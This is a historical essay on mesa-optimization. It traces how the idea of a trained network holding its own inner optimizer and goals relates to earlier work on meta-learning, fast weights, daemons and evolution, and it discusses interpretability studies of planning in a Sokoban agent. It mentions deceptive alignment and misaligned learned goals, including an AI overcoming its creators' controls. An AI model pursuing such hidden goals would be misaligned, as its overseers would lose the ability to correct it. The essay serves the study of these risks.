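Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They guessed that a plan would include two facts about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. In both cases, "never" was also a possible answer. They then trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that try to read such facts from the network's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations for a square,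 the probe gives each possible answer $c$ a score

$$s_c = u_c^{T} h$$

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The probes predicted the agent's future moves much better than similar probes that saw only the image of the level. Their predictions also became more accurate as the network did more computation, so it appeared to be refining a plan.

A probe can find information that a network holds but does not use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, then added the probe's vectors $u_c$ to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and the longer one as the path to take. The agent usually followed the altered plan. This is strong evidence that the plans help determine its actions.

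The plans developed like a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The ability to benefit from extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans.

Taufeeque and three colleagues traced more of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found groups of activations that represent moves in particular directions, and connections that extend a path from one square to the next. Stronger activations override weaker ones, so their strength works somewhat like an estimate of a path's value and determines when the network abandons one path and tries another. The process differs from a textbook search in other respects. For example, the network has no single representation of the whole position and considers each box separately.

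There is therefore a good case for calling this network a mesa-optimizer, at least if competition between partial paths counts as search and activation strength counts as an explicit objective. The plans the researchers found serve the goal that training rewarded, which was getting boxes onto their targets.

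## Which links to earlier work are documented and which were drawn afterwards

*Risks from Learned Optimization* drew openly on alignment writing about daemons and on machine-learning papers from the few years before it. Wiki editors and machine-learning researchers later connected it to most of the older work that now looks like its ancestry, because they noticed a resemblance. One unbroken chain of citations runs from the 1990s to the 2019 paper, but it covers results about learning algorithms, not the worry about misaligned goals.

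### Thirty-five references

Hubinger and colleagues cite 35 works, 28 of them dated 2016 to 2019. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on optimization daemons and Joe Cheal's article on the opposite of "meta" are listed without dates. The other five are older. The earliest are a 1997 game theory paper by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry about the absent-minded driver, and Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on measuring optimization. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the oldest machine-learning paper are both from 2014, and "Corrigibility" is from 2015. The machine-learning paper describes neural Turing machines, which are networks attached to a memory they can read and write.

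"Risks from Learned Optimization" cites none of the research on fixed-weight learning from 1987 to 2001, none of the simulations of evolved learners and none of the work on optimal rewards. It does cite Satinder Singh, who led the work on optimal rewards, but for a 2016 paper with Kareem Amin on inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues cite that paper for its method of observing an agent in a range of environments, which might help to reveal a mesa-objective. The citation is therefore no evidence that they had read Singh's earlier work.

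*Risks from Learned Optimization* also omits work that at least one of its five authors certainly knew. Scott Garrabrant, one of the five, had written *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski the year before. Its discussion of "subsystem alignment" covers closely related ideas, but the 2019 paper does not cite it. The paper also does not cite Jessica Taylor's two posts on daemons, which grew out of conversations that very probably included Garrabrant. An omission is therefore only weak evidence that the five did not know a work, if it came from someone in their own small circle. The evidence is somewhat stronger for a neural-network paper from 1990, which none of them would have come across in the ordinary course of their work.

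Documents trace the argument from human evolution to the 2019 paper through the daemon literature, since Arbital's classic example of a daemon is the human mind. Neither the Arbital entry nor the paper identifies which of the earlier essays on evolution the argument drew on.

### From the 1990s by way of 2016

Hubinger and colleagues regarded the recurrent networks of Duan, Wang and their colleagues as the closest existing research to mesa-optimization, although they described the results only as what the researchers "claim". They used the work of Andrychowicz and Duan to argue that, since a recurrent network can learn an optimization algorithm, a sufficiently expressive network might also learn the entire planning procedure that was built by hand into Universal Planning Networks.

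All three 2016 papers credit the 2001 experiments of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell. Those experiments therefore influenced "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) indirectly, through the 2016 papers, and at each step the later researchers explained what they were using.

The evidence is weaker for older work. Cotter and Conwell's proof, Schmidhuber's early designs and the Bengios' synaptic rules are cited only as background, and Duan and colleagues cite none of them. A background citation shows that the researchers knew of a paper, or at least of its relevance, but not that it affected their work.

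The three 2016 meta-learning papers provided evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm inside a network. The concern about goals cannot have come from them, because none of them raises it. Without these papers, the 2019 paper would have lacked its best existing examples but would probably have kept most of its arguments.

### The evidence for each link

The table separates links that the 2019 paper supports from links that other people made.

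| Earlier work | Who drew the link, and when | Evidence | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on daemons, about 2016 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Citation, and Hubinger's account of the 2018 summer programme | Documented influence |
| Christiano's posts, 2016 to 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Citations, and thanks for one particular distinction | Documented influence |
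| Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, 2008 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Citation for the unit | Documented influence, for the unit only |
| Yudkowsky's essays on human desires, 2007 | Not drawn in the 2019 paper | Similar arguments and a shared circle of writers | Influence likely but not documented |
| Recurrent networks of Duan and Wang, 2016 | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Citation as the closest existing research | Documented influence, as examples |
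| Hochreiter and colleagues, 2001 | The three 2016 papers; von Oswald and colleagues, 2022 | Citations in two steps; a place in a list of forerunners | Indirect documented influence on the learned-algorithm part; otherwise retrospective |
| Cotter and Conwell, 1990 | Andrychowicz and Wang, 2016, for learned learning only | Background citations | Weak indirect link |
| Schmidhuber's fast weights, 1992 | von Oswald and colleagues, 2022 | Stated debt and a shared formula | Documented influence on the transformer work; retrospective for the 2019 concept |
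| Chalmers's evolved learning rules, 1990 | von Oswald and colleagues, 2022 | A place in the same list | Retrospective |
| Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg on rewards, 2010 | Langosco and colleagues, 2021 | Citation to explain why agents learn proxies | Retrospective, and to goal misgeneralization |
| Ackley and Littman's agents, 1992 | Not in the 2019 references or the 2022 list | Resemblance only | No documented link |
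| Wei Dai's message, 2003 | Wiki editors, under the older heading "Optimization daemons" | Resemblance, and Dai's own account | Retrospective; probably an independent parallel |

Two rows need further qualification. The kind of link to Hochreiter's 2001 paper depends on which part of the concept is meant, since no citation connects the paper with the idea of a misaligned goal. In the row on optimal rewards, Langosco and colleagues were explaining failures in agents they did not claim were mesa-optimizers.

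### The message that its author forgot

The wiki entry on mesa-optimization by Rice and colleagues calls Dai's 2003 message "a similar idea", a phrase that predates the entry's current title. It already appeared in a version on the old LessWrong Wiki that explained Arbital's term "optimization daemons". That version can be no earlier than 8 March 2018, the date Rice and colleagues' current list gives for a Christiano post it links to, "Prize for probable problems". Ruben Bloom later rewrote the definition around mesa-optimization. Rob Bensinger then noticed that the rewritten entry didn't link to the 2019 paper and added a reference.

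The sentence about Dai kept its wording, but the rewrite changed the concept that Dai's message was compared with. The older comparison was arguably better, because the message and the Arbital entry both describe a created mind that overcomes its creator's controls.

In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, which was online by 26 February 2026, Dai recalled having largely forgotten the message until coming across a mention of it in the wiki entry, or possibly on a podcast. Dai believed that it had gone mostly unnoticed and that MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016. Dai also remembered hearing people talk about inner and outer alignment at a MIRI workshop on a mostly unrelated subject, and thinking that this was new.

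No other retrospective link in this history has evidence this good, because Dai, who wrote the 2003 message, doubts that it had any influence. Dai's memory of the workshop makes it unlikely that Dai personally passed the idea from that message to the people at MIRI. It does not prove that the two ideas differ, since people can fail to recognize an idea they once had and forgot.

The account is weaker on what happened inside MIRI, which Dai could only guess at. Someone there might have read the message in 2003 and forgotten the source, just as Dai forgot writing it. Rice and colleagues state that the Arbital entry appeared "probably in 2016", and Dai had seen their page, so Dai's "circa 2016" may repeat their estimate rather than independently confirm it.

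If Dai influenced the 2019 paper, it was much more likely through his 2018 comment on proxy goals, posted under Christiano's question about minimal circuits, than through the 2003 mailing-list message. Hubinger and colleagues cite Christiano's post and make a similar argument about proxies, but they do not mention Dai's comment. The comment and the 2003 message both use the example of genes that built brains with other aims.

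Dai also named the section on "philosophical crisis" in *Creating Friendly AI* as a probable influence on the message itself. In that section, an AI comes across something that breaks it loose from its programmers, such as a deliberate lie or a prejudice they did not know they had. This helps explain why so much of the message is about arguments for friendliness that a superintelligence might find silly.

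Dai recalled that the podcast credited the message with the first description of the analogy between evolution and AI alignment. That claim is too broad, because Yudkowsky had applied evolution to the goals of an AI in 2001, though he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A narrower and more plausible claim is that Dai was early in comparing how genes lost control of human brains with how designers might lose control of an AI.

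### How fast weights joined the history

Transformer research connected mesa-optimization with the neural-network papers of the 1980s and 1990s, though other people may have made the connection earlier. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues listed ten works on meta-learning, published from 1987 to 2021, as forerunners. Cotter and Conwell are not among them, even though their proof concerns exactly the ability a transformer needs to learn with fixed weights.

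Most of the ten works are linked only by appearing in the list. The exception is Schmidhuber's fast weights, which Imanol Schlag and colleagues had shown in 2021 to be equivalent to linear attention. Fast weights are an acknowledged influence on the work containing the list, but that documented influence does not extend to Hubinger and colleagues, who did not cite them.

The next paper made the connection more specific. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item $s_{t+1}$ in a sequence, and proposed that the networks fit a small model $\Phi$ to the sequence as they read it. The inner objective is

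$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

They described the numbers in $\Phi$ as an implicit type of fast weights, held in the network's short-term memory. Their coauthor Razvan Pascanu had led the 2017 work on learned planning that Hubinger and colleagues cite, so the two literatures shared at least one researcher.

The comparison with fast weights can be checked by arithmetic. Suppose each key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ is a single number. A simple fast-weight memory adds up their products, while the "mesa-layer" that the 2023 paper proposed finds the multiplier that best fits all the pairs:

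$$F = \sum_i v_i k_i, \qquad \hat{\Phi} = \frac{\sum_i v_i k_i}{\sum_i k_i^2 + 1/\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the layer favours small multipliers. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) follow the rule $v = 3k$, and their fast-weight sum $F$ is 15. If $\lambda$ is very large, the mesa-layer divides 15 by $1 + 4$ and gets 3, the correct multiplier. For two copies of (1, 3), $F$ is 6 and the divisor is 2, which again gives 3. A fast-weight memory with one fixed scaling cannot get 3 in both cases, since a scaling of 0.2 turns 15 into 3 but 6 into 1.2.

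If $\lambda$ is very small, $1/\lambda$ dominates the divisor and $\hat{\Phi}$ is close to $\lambda F$, so the mesa-layer behaves like a rescaled fast-weight memory. *MesaNet* describes the layer as perhaps most closely related to Schmidhuber's 1992 fast weights, but with the best possible fit instead of simple addition.

*MesaNet* also explains its relation to the 2019 concept, stating that training discovers the inner objectives but not the optimizers. The designers fixed the squared-error form of the objective, and training determines which inputs and targets go into it. The paper traces the broader idea of defining a layer's output through an optimization problem at least as far back as John Hopfield's energy-based networks of 1984. A historian can therefore trace a single component to several ancestors, depending on which of its features they follow.

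Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the training data in their earlier transformer experiments had "forced" the networks to learn from examples, while next-item prediction, the task in their later paper, does not explicitly require this. Hochreiter's 2001 networks were also forced to learn from examples, because they were trained on one unfamiliar function after another. That makes them weaker precursors of mesa-optimization and brings them closer to meta-optimization.

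### Priority for learning to learn

Schmidhuber claims priority for his 1987 thesis on learning to learn, and Kirsch also cites the thesis, along with Hochreiter's 2001 paper, for the aim of learning the learning algorithm itself. Schmidhuber's claim may be right, but it has no bearing on who first worried about inner goals.

Kirsch pursued the subject so that AI systems could improve their own learning algorithms and progress would no longer depend on what human engineers could design. Kirsch therefore treated the remaining human-designed parts as a limitation. Hubinger and colleagues instead see a source of risk when training, rather than a programmer, produces the procedure.

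Links to earlier work on inherited goals are much less well documented. The 2022 list connects Chalmers's evolved *learning rules* with mesa-optimization, but his networks received the correct answers from the experimenter and had no goals of their own to inherit. Ackley and Littman's agents did inherit goals, so they are closer to the part of the concept about divergent objectives. Their work does not appear in the 2019 references, the 2022 list or the wiki's short history. Someone may have drawn the link elsewhere, but no citation connects these agents with the coining of the term.

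### A timeline that begins in 1943

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of mesa-optimizers* shows how a history can go wrong when someone traces it backwards from the finished concept. It starts with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's mathematical model of the neuron in July 1943, moves through optimization theory in the 1960s and 1970s and reinforcement learning in the 1980s and 1990s, then jumps to the successes of deep learning in 2015.

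All of these are prerequisites in some sense, since a mesa-optimizer in a neural network requires neural networks, optimization and usually some kind of goal. But the same entries could open a timeline of image recognition or game-playing programs, and they do not explain why anyone came to suspect that a trained network might have a goal of its own. The timeline omits the works that could explain this: Dai's message, the daemon literature, and the meta-learning papers of 2001 and 2016.

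The timeline's account of 2019 is also unreliable. It lists the paper's authors as Hubinger, Chris Hilton, Ajeya Cotra, Shan Jones and Paul Christiano. Only Hubinger is correct, and the real authors thanked Christiano, among others, for comments. The timeline names the Future of Humanity Institute as the publisher, although the paper credits MIRI with supporting the research. It also says deceptive alignment was introduced between 2020 and 2022, but the 2019 paper has a whole section on it.

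The wiki's list of posts tagged "Mesa-Optimization" has a milder version of the same problem. The oldest post, Stuart Armstrong's "Satisficers want to become maximisers", dates from October 2011, almost eight years before the term appeared. Armstrong also commented on drafts of the 2019 paper, so his post could have influenced it. But the tag shows only that some reader thought the post relevant, and gives no reason that a historian could check.

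### When a later link is worth drawing

The strongest argument for retrospective links is that they can reveal a mechanism that people described in different words. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues wrote of a "subordinate learning algorithm" inside a recurrent network, and offered gradient descent as "an optimization technique in the space of learning algorithms". Hubinger and colleagues define a base optimizer in their glossary as one that "searches through algorithms according to some objective". Both groups describe the same two-level arrangement, and neither needed the other's vocabulary to do so. A researcher who sees this can reuse the older results, including the finding that longer training sequences produced a slower but more precise inner learner.

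Links drawn afterwards can also lead to new work. Von Oswald and colleagues took a formula from the comparison between attention and fast weights, looked for it in trained networks, and found it. Ackley and Littman observed that good inborn behaviour can shield a bad inherited goal from selection. Their observation could suggest experiments on trained networks too, whether or not any alignment researcher had read it before 2019.

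The objection to links drawn afterwards is that they can misrepresent what earlier researchers were trying to do. Hochreiter and colleagues wanted the subordinate algorithm. By Skinner's standard, a historian may say that they searched for a learning algorithm, because they would have accepted that description. Saying that they discovered an alignment problem would credit them with a worry they did not state, and would make the problem appear to have been recognized and then neglected for 18 years.

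Dai stated the worry plainly in the message, with the example that alignment writers still use, but did not mention a training process. Calling the message an early account of mesa-optimization therefore reads into it a base optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues took from machine learning.
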